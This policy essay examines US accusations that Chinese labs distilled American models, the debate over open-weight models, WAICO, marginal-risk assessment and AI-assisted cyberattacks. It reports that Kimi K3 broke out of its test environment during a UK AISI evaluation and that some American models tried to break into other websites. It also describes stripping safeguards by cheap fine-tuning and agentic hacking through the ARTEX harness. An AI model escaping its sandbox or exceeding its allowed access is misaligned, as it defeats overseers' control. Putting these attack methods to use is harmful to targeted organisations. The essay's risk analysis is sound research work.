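The US government took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities of running coordinated campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He also said the copying could strip out guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House planned to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar reports that the State Department asked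 American diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

The dispute sharpened after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bessent Says Trump Administration Will Scrutinize Open Source AI Models*. A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that identifies its source. Outsiders could look for such patterns in the published weights, which would make them useful evidence, but they would not prove covert copying because a Chinese developer could also pick up American models' answers from public web pages.

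On 22 July Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to get round export controls (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). If true, the second allegation would better explain how a company short of chips built such a large model. In November, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese companies' access to rented computing power overseas.

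Bessent made the threat of punishment explicit on the same day as Kratsios's post, saying that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). American companies need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List.

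The fullest official statement is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), released on 8 September. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development and said DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost figure was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

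Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, more than six months after R1. Later updates of the two models might explain some of the newer names, but GPT-5 still falls outside the agencies' own dates. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download. These mistakes do not clear the companies, but they make the claims about Kimi K3 harder to trust without seeing the evidence.

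The agencies advised American companies to check identities more strictly and share intelligence about suspicious accounts. They also suggested quietly giving suspected distillers altered answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a provider could move such customers to a weaker model without telling them. These defences would make copying more expensive without banning Chinese models, but legitimate customers wrongly suspected of distillation would pay for bad answers without knowing why.

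#### China's reply

China's commerce ministry responded to the accusations twice. On 27 July it said they had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, as translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, apparently to suggest that Chinese companies had no time to copy. It also urged Washington to respect the principles of a market economy and fair competition, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den ABD'ye yapay zeka şirketlerine yaptırım tehdidini durdurma çağrısı*.

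The second reply came on 9 September, a day after the advisory. In Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accuses American AI companies of abusing their dominant position by putting broad geographic restrictions and other "unfair terms" in their user agreements. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

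The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, and the US agencies call distillation a legitimate technique. The ministry also says American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models, but this example is weaker because many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that allow it. Anthropic's terms forbid distillation, and the companies it accuses allegedly used false accounts. Whether breaking those terms is theft is a separate legal question, but Bessent assumes it is when he threatens sanctions.

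### Restricting Chinese models

Bessent threatened companies that copy American models, but some officials want to keep Chinese models out of the United States however their makers trained them. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models before Kimi K3 revived the idea. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. A source told Axios that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Bessent has also raised the milder possibility that American companies should disclose their use of Chinese models.

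The strongest argument for a ban is that dependence is easier to prevent than to reverse. Once thousands of companies have built products on Qwen, any government will hesitate to make them rebuild. A ban would also keep insecure code written by Chinese models out of American software, at least at companies that obeyed it.

A ban would immediately hurt American companies that use the models because they are cheap. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the US government not to cut off their access, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, which has an obvious interest in quoting them. Axios warns that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose complaints about distillation helped prompt the debate.

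| Worry | Effect of a US ban on Chinese models | Effect of better American open models |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Ends most legal use at home, but developers abroad carry on | Could reduce it everywhere if the models are cheap and new versions arrive regularly |
| Censorship and insecure code | Protects American products, though not imported software | Helps the users who switch |
| Data sent to China | Blocks the Chinese apps, along with copies that were safe on American servers | Helps only people who would otherwise have used a Chinese company's service |
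| Attackers | Very little, because they already have copies | Little, unless Chinese developers adopt better safeguards too |
| American lead | May cost Chinese companies revenue and reputation | Could narrow it, because Chinese laboratories can study the weights |

### Competing with American open models

Bessent has supported competition as well as sanctions. On 15 September he told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to pushing back against China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The Hudson Institute similarly warns that broad restrictions on American models push foreign developers towards Chinese ones.

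Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes the safety case for this approach. He accepts that open models carry special risks, but argues that if the United States stopped releasing them, the world would use Chinese ones instead, which would probably be more dangerous. He thinks American researchers are better placed to remove hazardous abilities from open models and build lasting guardrails, because the country leads in safety research and has an estimated 75 percent of the world's computing capacity. The United States could then share its methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

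Hedlin also thinks competing would make an agreement with China easier. Chinese officials would have less reason to see limits on open models as an attack on their industry if American companies had to obey the same limits.

He recommends three measures. The government would promise to pay developers for open models that met set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, from a budget in the tens of billions of dollars. Federal agencies that benefit from running and adapting their own models would favour secure American open models over closed ones. The leading closed laboratories would consider selling distillation rights, so that American open-model companies could legally train on the answers of the laboratories' models.

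The plan would do more to reduce dependence on Chinese models than to improve security. A company choosing a model for customer service may well prefer a good American one, but an attacker will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. American open models would make attacks harder only if their safeguards lasted and Chinese developers copied those safeguards.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain with the leading laboratories rather than a subsidy. Antitrust law limits how far competing companies can cooperate, and the laboratories have asked Congress for a legal safe harbor that would let them work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. A laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk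 evaluation.

The schedule is meant to let developers plan around American open models. Companies now release these models when it suits them, so developers often choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Regular releases would also bring down prices, because any company could host the models and hosts would have to compete. The Manhattan Institute notes that the laboratories now keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. Publishing the weights would make distillation easier still, so how much of its lead the United States gave up under the bargain would depend on how far the released models trailed the best closed ones.

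The laboratories might also turn the bargain down. Anthropic says it already shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, and the security agencies have urged the whole industry to do the same. If existing law already lets the companies do most of what they want, they may not be willing to publish a valuable model in exchange for the safe harbor. Another difficulty is that if a model failed the risk evaluation, the American release would be delayed or cancelled, while a Chinese company could publish a similar model without passing the American test. Developers who had been waiting for the American version would have a good reason to go back to Qwen.

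## The case for keeping weights open

Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute want American open models mainly in response to Chinese ones. Others value open publication whoever does it, arguing that it lets outsiders find faults in a model, lets defenders run it on their own machines, and stops a few companies and two governments from deciding who may have AI. The Chinese government also defends open source as part of its offer to developing countries, though it attaches conditions.

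### Outside research

A customer of a closed service sees only the model's answers, but a researcher who has the weights can record what happens inside the model as it answers, and change some of the weights to see which behaviour changes. She can also give the same weights to a colleague who wants to check her result.

Outsiders have found faults in open models that their developers had no reason to advertise. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a China Media Project report on a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

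But a tester can put political questions to a closed model too, and some safety research works through a company's API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of both Meta's open Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them. As few as ten hostile examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost under 20 cents through OpenAI's service. Open weights help most with research that has to look inside a model, such as a search for a hidden backdoor.

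Faults in an open-weight model are harder to correct than to find. In open-source software, a programmer can read the faulty line, fix it and send the fix to the project that everyone downloads. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a researcher who retrains her own copy can't update anyone else's. Retraining may also fail to correct the fault, as some Japanese companies found.

### Defence on one's own machines

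Logs can contain passwords and customer records, so a company under attack may not want to send them to an outside AI service. It can analyse them on its own servers with an open-weight model, and no supplier can refuse the request or close the account halfway through. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for this reason after its break-in.

Attackers and defenders can download the same model, so the benefit depends on which side uses it better. Defenders know their own networks and can adapt a model to them. But the hardware needed to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars, according to Graham Webster in Tech Policy Press. A large bank can afford that, while a small water company would have to rent the model from a host or use a weaker one.

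A closed developer could instead give vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model. This would serve large American companies well, but it would do less for a hospital in Kampala that is unknown to American AI developers. Organisations like that have the most to gain from weights they can download.

### A few firms and two governments

If only one company can supply a capable model, it sets the price, chooses the customers and decides what the model will refuse to discuss. Its government can also order it to cut people off. Few places could end such a monopoly, according to figures gathered by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent), and 30 of them offer the graphics chips, or GPUs, that advanced AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with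 GPUs, and the rest of the world has 52.

Publishing weights makes customers less dependent on a single supplier, because competing hosts can offer the same model. Takshashila lists undermining American laboratories' income among the reasons for China's open releases. These releases benefit Chinese companies as well as foreign customers. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls publication a "brilliant move" because it spreads knowledge faster among Chinese companies.

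Some Western supporters want their own governments to act on the same reasoning. Just Security's *Open Source AI The Overlooked National Security Imperative* recommends new funding, changes to government purchasing and international agreements to support open-source AI. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) point out in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that both the American and Chinese AI action plans now call for open models, a change of direction for the United States.

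Open weights spread the use of AI much further than the ability to make it. A ministry in Nairobi that downloads Qwen can run and adapt it but can't train its successor, so companies in Hangzhou or California still decide what the next model will be like. Publishing the weights mainly weakens those companies' power to exclude people and charge high prices. It also gives criminals the same freedom as everyone else, and Gomes accepts that the two effects can't be separated.

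### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Gomes mainly argues that restricting open weights may shift risk elsewhere without reducing it. If a government closes the easy routes to AI without offering alternatives, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. He would leave weights open and supervise the chips that run them.

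| Step in the argument | Support Gomes offers | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Few countries can train advanced models | Counts of cloud regions and computing clusters | Direct evidence |
| Open weights let other countries run and adapt AI | Small, compressed models that run on ordinary hardware | Direct evidence for small models |
| Restriction drives use out of sight | Chip smuggling and office workers' use of banned AI tools | Evidence about other restrictions, applied by analogy |
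| Restriction leaves the fine-tuning problem unsolved | Qi and colleagues' attacks on an open and a closed model | Experiment |
| Controls on files that anyone can copy tend to fail | US limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s | Analogy |
| Supervised chips and international inspection would work better | Nuclear inspections, aviation safety and early technical prototypes | Mostly analogy |

The argument depends mostly on the displacement claim. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get round bans on AI they want, but neither measures what happens when a developer keeps its weights private, or how many people a ban deters. If a rule stops nine out of ten users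 and the tenth continues in secret, that user is harder to monitor, but total use is still much lower.

Gomes also says that a restriction would keep more users visible to auditors if it came with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. His objection therefore applies to bans that offer users nothing in return, so it is narrower than his title suggests.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that closed models are also vulnerable, but less so, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect customers' examples or withdraw the service.

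The comparison with encryption holds only for weights that have already been published. American limits on exporting encryption failed partly because anyone could copy the code, and published weights are just as easy to copy. But a competent programmer could also write encryption software from published mathematics, whereas few organisations can train an advanced model, by Gomes's own figures, so a government has only a handful of developers to deal with before a release.

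Gomes's alternative relies on chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that checks how they are used. Such a chip could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about it. An international body, modelled loosely on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would set the rules. Existing chips would keep working for years without these controls, which he compares to the gradual phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals. The comparison understates the risk, because one old chip is enough to strip the safeguards from a small model.

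Gomes's proposed rules also have a gap that he criticises in European law. He objects that European guidelines place duties only on people who modify a model substantially, even though removing its safeguards takes almost no computing power. His rule for logging training runs would apply only above a set amount of computing, so it would miss the same modifications.

### Beijing's argument

Xi set out the Chinese government's view at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" to promote growth (*Full text*, official English version; Xi, 2026). He then said AI must be "secure and controllable", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He also opposed stretching national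 security too far in AI, which Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reads as a dig at the United States.

China presents its case for open weights as a matter of fairness between countries. Xi says that AI embodies humanity's collective wisdom and that leaving developing countries behind would create a "new historical injustice". Sheehan connects the phrase to China's official history, in which foreign powers could victimise the country because it had missed the industrial revolution. On this view, a country that restricts AI in the name of safety may simply be protecting its lead.

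Beijing applied similar reasoning to American calls for a slowdown. In a September 2026 letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American laboratories to slow down together so that safeguards and regulators could keep up. The Trump administration refused, saying China was not slowing down. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium recounts on the Trivium China Podcast that China then rejected a coordinated slowdown. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's letter a "self-serving bid for profit". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that addressed some of the existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy.

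Schaefer thinks that Beijing takes the risks seriously but does not accept that Chinese progress is the problem. A pause would keep the leaders ahead, so a country that is behind has reason to refuse one however dangerous it thinks AI is. Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that slowing competitors is becoming as important to Washington as staying ahead. But China could refuse a pause without keeping weights open, by letting its companies train ever stronger models and forbidding them to publish the weights.

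### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, to promote its approach. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

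Klerk.ru's Russian summary, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, says WAICO is meant to help members exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and education projects. Xi separately promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and access to a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan suspects that China will deliver less than it did under the Belt and Road Initiative, its earlier programme to build infrastructure abroad, because government revenue has shrunk.

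Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other international AI agreements and bodies. They scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the European Union's AI Act –2. They conclude that no existing organisation combines WAICO's open membership with its focus on development. That conclusion depends partly on the cutoff they chose, since UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scored +1. In June 2026, before the signing, WAICO rated only one out of five for formal structures such as a secretariat, a budget and voting rules.

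Joining WAICO does not guarantee a country access to future Chinese models. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that neither Xi's speech nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models, though it expects China to keep releasing them for now. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

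### A gift that China could stop giving

Sceptics see open weights as a way for China to gain influence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's releases to Huawei's expansion in telecoms, arguing that China gives away the model, sells the technology around it and benefits from the resulting dependence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that the models' wide use strengthens China's bid to write international rules through WAICO. Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread Chinese models could also ration them.

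Xi's promise on open source leaves room for China to stop publishing its best models. Sheehan notes that the line repeats language from 2023, and says he would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed. Webster traces the wording to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. Colville, in *AI Under Heaven—01*, adds that state media also use "open source" for chip designs, so China could keep the promise without publishing its best models. Beijing has since drafted export controls that could cover some of them.

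Open models give China less leverage than the Huawei comparison suggests, because a downloaded model, unlike a telecoms network, doesn't need parts or maintenance from its supplier. China's chip shortage also makes it difficult to sell the surrounding technology. The Jamestown Foundation reports that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity is limited.

The releases could also end for commercial reasons, which would affect foreign users in much the same way as a government decision to stop them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Schaefer points out that larger models cost more to train and so increase the temptation to charge for access.

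### What adopting countries want

Governments in developing countries have their own reasons to want open weights, including lower prices, models that work in local languages, control over their data and a second supplier if the first cuts them off. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that most countries have no leading AI laboratory, so an offer of protection from exclusion matters to them. Much of the debate, however, treats other countries as territory to be won. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* likens Beijing's hopes to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside, with developing countries as the countryside.

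Small models are the useful ones for a country with few GPUs. Gomes points out that they can run on conventional servers, whereas buying API access sends national data to a foreign company. He considers this dependence a lasting problem, even though running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024.

Governments and citizens may want different things from these models. A Ugandan official might be content with a chatbot that softens criticism of the government, while a Ugandan journalist would not. Open weights let local developers try to remove the bias, but somebody has to notice it and pay for the work.

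Some Asian governments use Chinese models without joining Chinese institutions. Japan and Singapore have backed models built on DeepSeek or Qwen, but neither is among the 29 original signatories listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, which include Indonesia and Malaysia. Taiwan wants to depend less on Chinese models and is developing its own with government data, traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities. Although Beijing talks about cultural diversity, Costigan doubts that it would support this.

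No member of the European Union is on the list either. Europe has its own publisher, Mistral, so it needs Chinese weights less than Uganda does. It also has reason to be cautious about them, because three European assessments cited by the Jamestown Foundation found that leading Chinese models give distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A Polish ministry could reasonably use Qwen to sort invoices and refuse to let it answer the public's questions about the war.

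These countries would gain most from having several publishers of open-weight models in different places, and from keeping copies of the models they rely on. A Chinese decision to stop publishing would hurt them as much as an American ban that spread to US allies.

### Limits for the most capable models

Supporters of open weights concede a good deal about the most capable models. Gomes does not claim that open models are inherently safe, and he accepts that licensing, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. His proposed rules go further than he acknowledges, because they would require models trained with roughly as much computing as today's best to run on registered hardware that prevents unauthorised copies. Nobody could download such a model and run it on a machine of their choosing, so it would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

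The Chinese government has also kept open the option of imposing limits. Near the end of his speech, Xi called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies tells DigiChina that this is his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

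Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing restrict open models, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the models are trained to follow some political limits. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could make it do so. The Trivium podcast likewise says only a major security incident might change Beijing's mind. Based on China's conduct during COVID-19, it suggests that China would then stop releasing open models without sharing what had happened. Countries that had built on Chinese models would get no new versions, and might never learn what was wrong with the ones they already had.

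## How much danger an open release adds

The three views rest on different guesses about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of tools already available. If a new open-weight model gives attackers little they couldn't already get, banning it would do little for American security, and the two governments would have little to oversee together. If it gives them a lot, Gomes's fear that restrictions push people towards other tools matters less. Few developers have measured the difference. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risk, and the developer Z.ai wrote a guide to the subject, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what people can already use.

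### Estimating marginal risk

An assessor estimates marginal risk by choosing a baseline, measuring the new model at its most dangerous, and taking the difference. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They want assessors to name a specific threat, work out how much of that harm would happen anyway and how well existing defences cope, and only then estimate what open models add. When they reviewed research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, they found too little evidence to estimate the added risk.

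The danger added by an open release can be measured against ordinary internet search, a closed model with its filters running, or the best open-weight model already published. An attacker who can't use the new model will fall back on whichever of these works best, so that is the right comparison for a decision about one release. Internet search is the better comparison for judging how much danger AI as a whole has added.

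Evaluators have to modify an open-weight model to measure how dangerous it can be. Tse and colleagues would judge such a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do, even if the released version refuses. Prompting the released version gives only a minimum estimate of the danger, because someone else may find a better prompt or train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grew as models got larger. Testing only the released version would therefore mislead most about the largest models.

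Novices who could not remove a model's refusals themselves can still download a copy that a professional team has altered and published.

Much depends on these choices, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose testers give volunteers 100 tasks an attacker would have to carry out.

| What the volunteers use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Internet search only | 10 |
| Closed model with its filters running | 20 |
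| Best existing open-weight model, refusals removed | 30 |
| New open-weight model as published | 15 |
| New open-weight model, refusals removed and retrained for the tasks | 36 |

As published, the new model adds five tasks to what people can do with a search engine and is less useful to an attacker than the closed model. After retraining, it adds 26 tasks to what people can do with a search engine, 16 to what they can do with the closed model and six to what they can do with the older open model. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, but the last is the most relevant to whether it should publish, because attackers already have the older open model.

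But that comparison can miss danger that builds up over several releases. Suppose attackers can complete 30 tasks, and a rule allows any release that adds fewer than ten. If developers publish five models in a row that each add six, all five pass, and attackers can then complete 60. If American and Chinese developers take turns, each can correctly say that its own model adds little to what the other's last model made possible. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn of this build-up and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Comparing releases with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of the year, would reveal it. The two governments would need to use the same baseline, however, or each could still leave the other's releases out of its total.

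Task scores can also mislead because many attacks fail if a single step goes wrong. If an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, the whole attack works about 3 percent of the time. Raising the chance at each step to 60 percent raises the total to only about 8 percent, but going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from about 33 percent to 59. The same ten-point improvement adds far more danger when models are already good. Assessors therefore need to pay most attention to the steps where attackers usually fail, which Tse and colleagues call bottleneck capabilities.

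The harm also depends on how well potential targets are defended. The same model could be tolerable in a country where hospitals patch their systems within days and dangerous in one where they take a year. Since an open release reaches both countries, an assessor who considers only the better-defended one will underestimate the risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usefulness of comparing open models with closed ones depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier. Three estimates from 2026 all put that lag at less than a year, though they measure different things.

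In May, Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score of general ability and counts the months until an open-weight model matches a closed model's score. The combined score depends less on the quirks of any one test, but it can hide fields in which open models are much further behind or have already caught up.

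In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tasks. It looked only at hacking and warned against applying that figure more widely. A model that can find a flaw in a web server may not help someone grow a virus.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts from many countries, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. It relies on measurements by others, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its figure is less precise than those measurements, which allows for differences between fields.

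All of these estimates probably make open models look a little closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can train for the popular benchmarks, and outsiders can compare open models only with the closed ones they know about. A laboratory may be using a stronger model internally.

Distillation may partly explain why the lag is so short. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies that distil American models on a large scale develop their own significantly faster. The agencies don't estimate how many months this saves, so their advisory doesn't show how much the lag would grow if American companies stopped the distillation.

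Many attackers use models well behind the best open ones because they care about cost. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, told NDTV in August that it had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which it thought too expensive for hackers to run (*Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from groups with plenty of computing power and expertise. These barriers weaken as prices fall and as developers transfer the abilities of large models to smaller ones.

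The lag gives defenders some warning. When a closed model shows a new ability to find software flaws, companies have perhaps four to seven months to fix those flaws before an open-weight model can find them too. They get that time only if the closed model's developer tells them what it can do. The lag also limits what one company can achieve by not publishing its model's weights. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable model in two months, publishing now brings the danger forward by two months, which may still matter a lot to a hospital that needs six weeks to patch its systems.

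### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the fullest published assessment of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

Researchers collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model could browse the web while it worked. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered versions with leading open and closed models on tests of dangerous ability.

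The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could do in biology with other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over the best of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is good evidence about the danger in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's staff knew the model and had far more computing power than most criminals, so an ordinary attacker would probably have got less out of it. But OpenAI was judging its own product against danger levels it had set itself. It also tested what the model could do without measuring how much a person could achieve with it. Someone with better training methods might later get more from the same weights.

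Newer models have made the comparison with o3 out of date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so if the lag is under a year, the best open-weight models had caught up with it by the spring of 2026. Newer open-weight models can also do more on their own. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment during an evaluation by UK AISI. It did not try to break into other companies' websites, as some American models had, but researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls.

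In 2025, OpenAI could reassure people about gpt-oss by showing that it was weaker than a model anyone could already use. That argument now works less well for hacking, because American companies have spent months restricting access to their most capable systems. Anthropic, for example, offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive work. An open-weight model that only matched Mythos Preview would still add a great deal of risk, because the public has never had access to Mythos Preview.

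A developer repeating OpenAI's study now would therefore need to make new comparisons and test the model with the tools attackers give it. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer changes a model's training, design, tools or form of release, because old results may no longer apply.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

Most evidence of misuse comes from cyberattacks. On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike published details of a campaign by a Chinese-linked espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda. The group used DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, starting on 17 October. The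 targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of the organisations it attacked, where it had installed a backdoor. The company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence.

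Vapor Panda ran the models through ARTEX, a software harness that lets a model run commands, records what it finds, and divides an intrusion into tasks. One agent hands work to others, and if a route fails they try another. A person still chose the targets and stepped in at important points with instructions in Chinese. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a stolen four-year-old copy of a mail server's directory, which contained keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. DeepSeek contributed to that attack, but so did the stolen file and the unchanged keys.

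AI made Vapor Panda much faster. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes the company's view that the breadth of the attack likely let one operator use more techniques against more targets than would be feasible by hand. Both claims compare hacking with AI to hacking without it. How much DeepSeek's open release added depends on what Vapor Panda would have done if DeepSeek had kept its weights private.

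It could have used other models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other hackers have managed to use closed American models. TeamT5 says a group called Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. In a campaign that the security company Deepwatch described in July 2026, attackers used DeepSeek to plan and Claude Code to carry out the commands.

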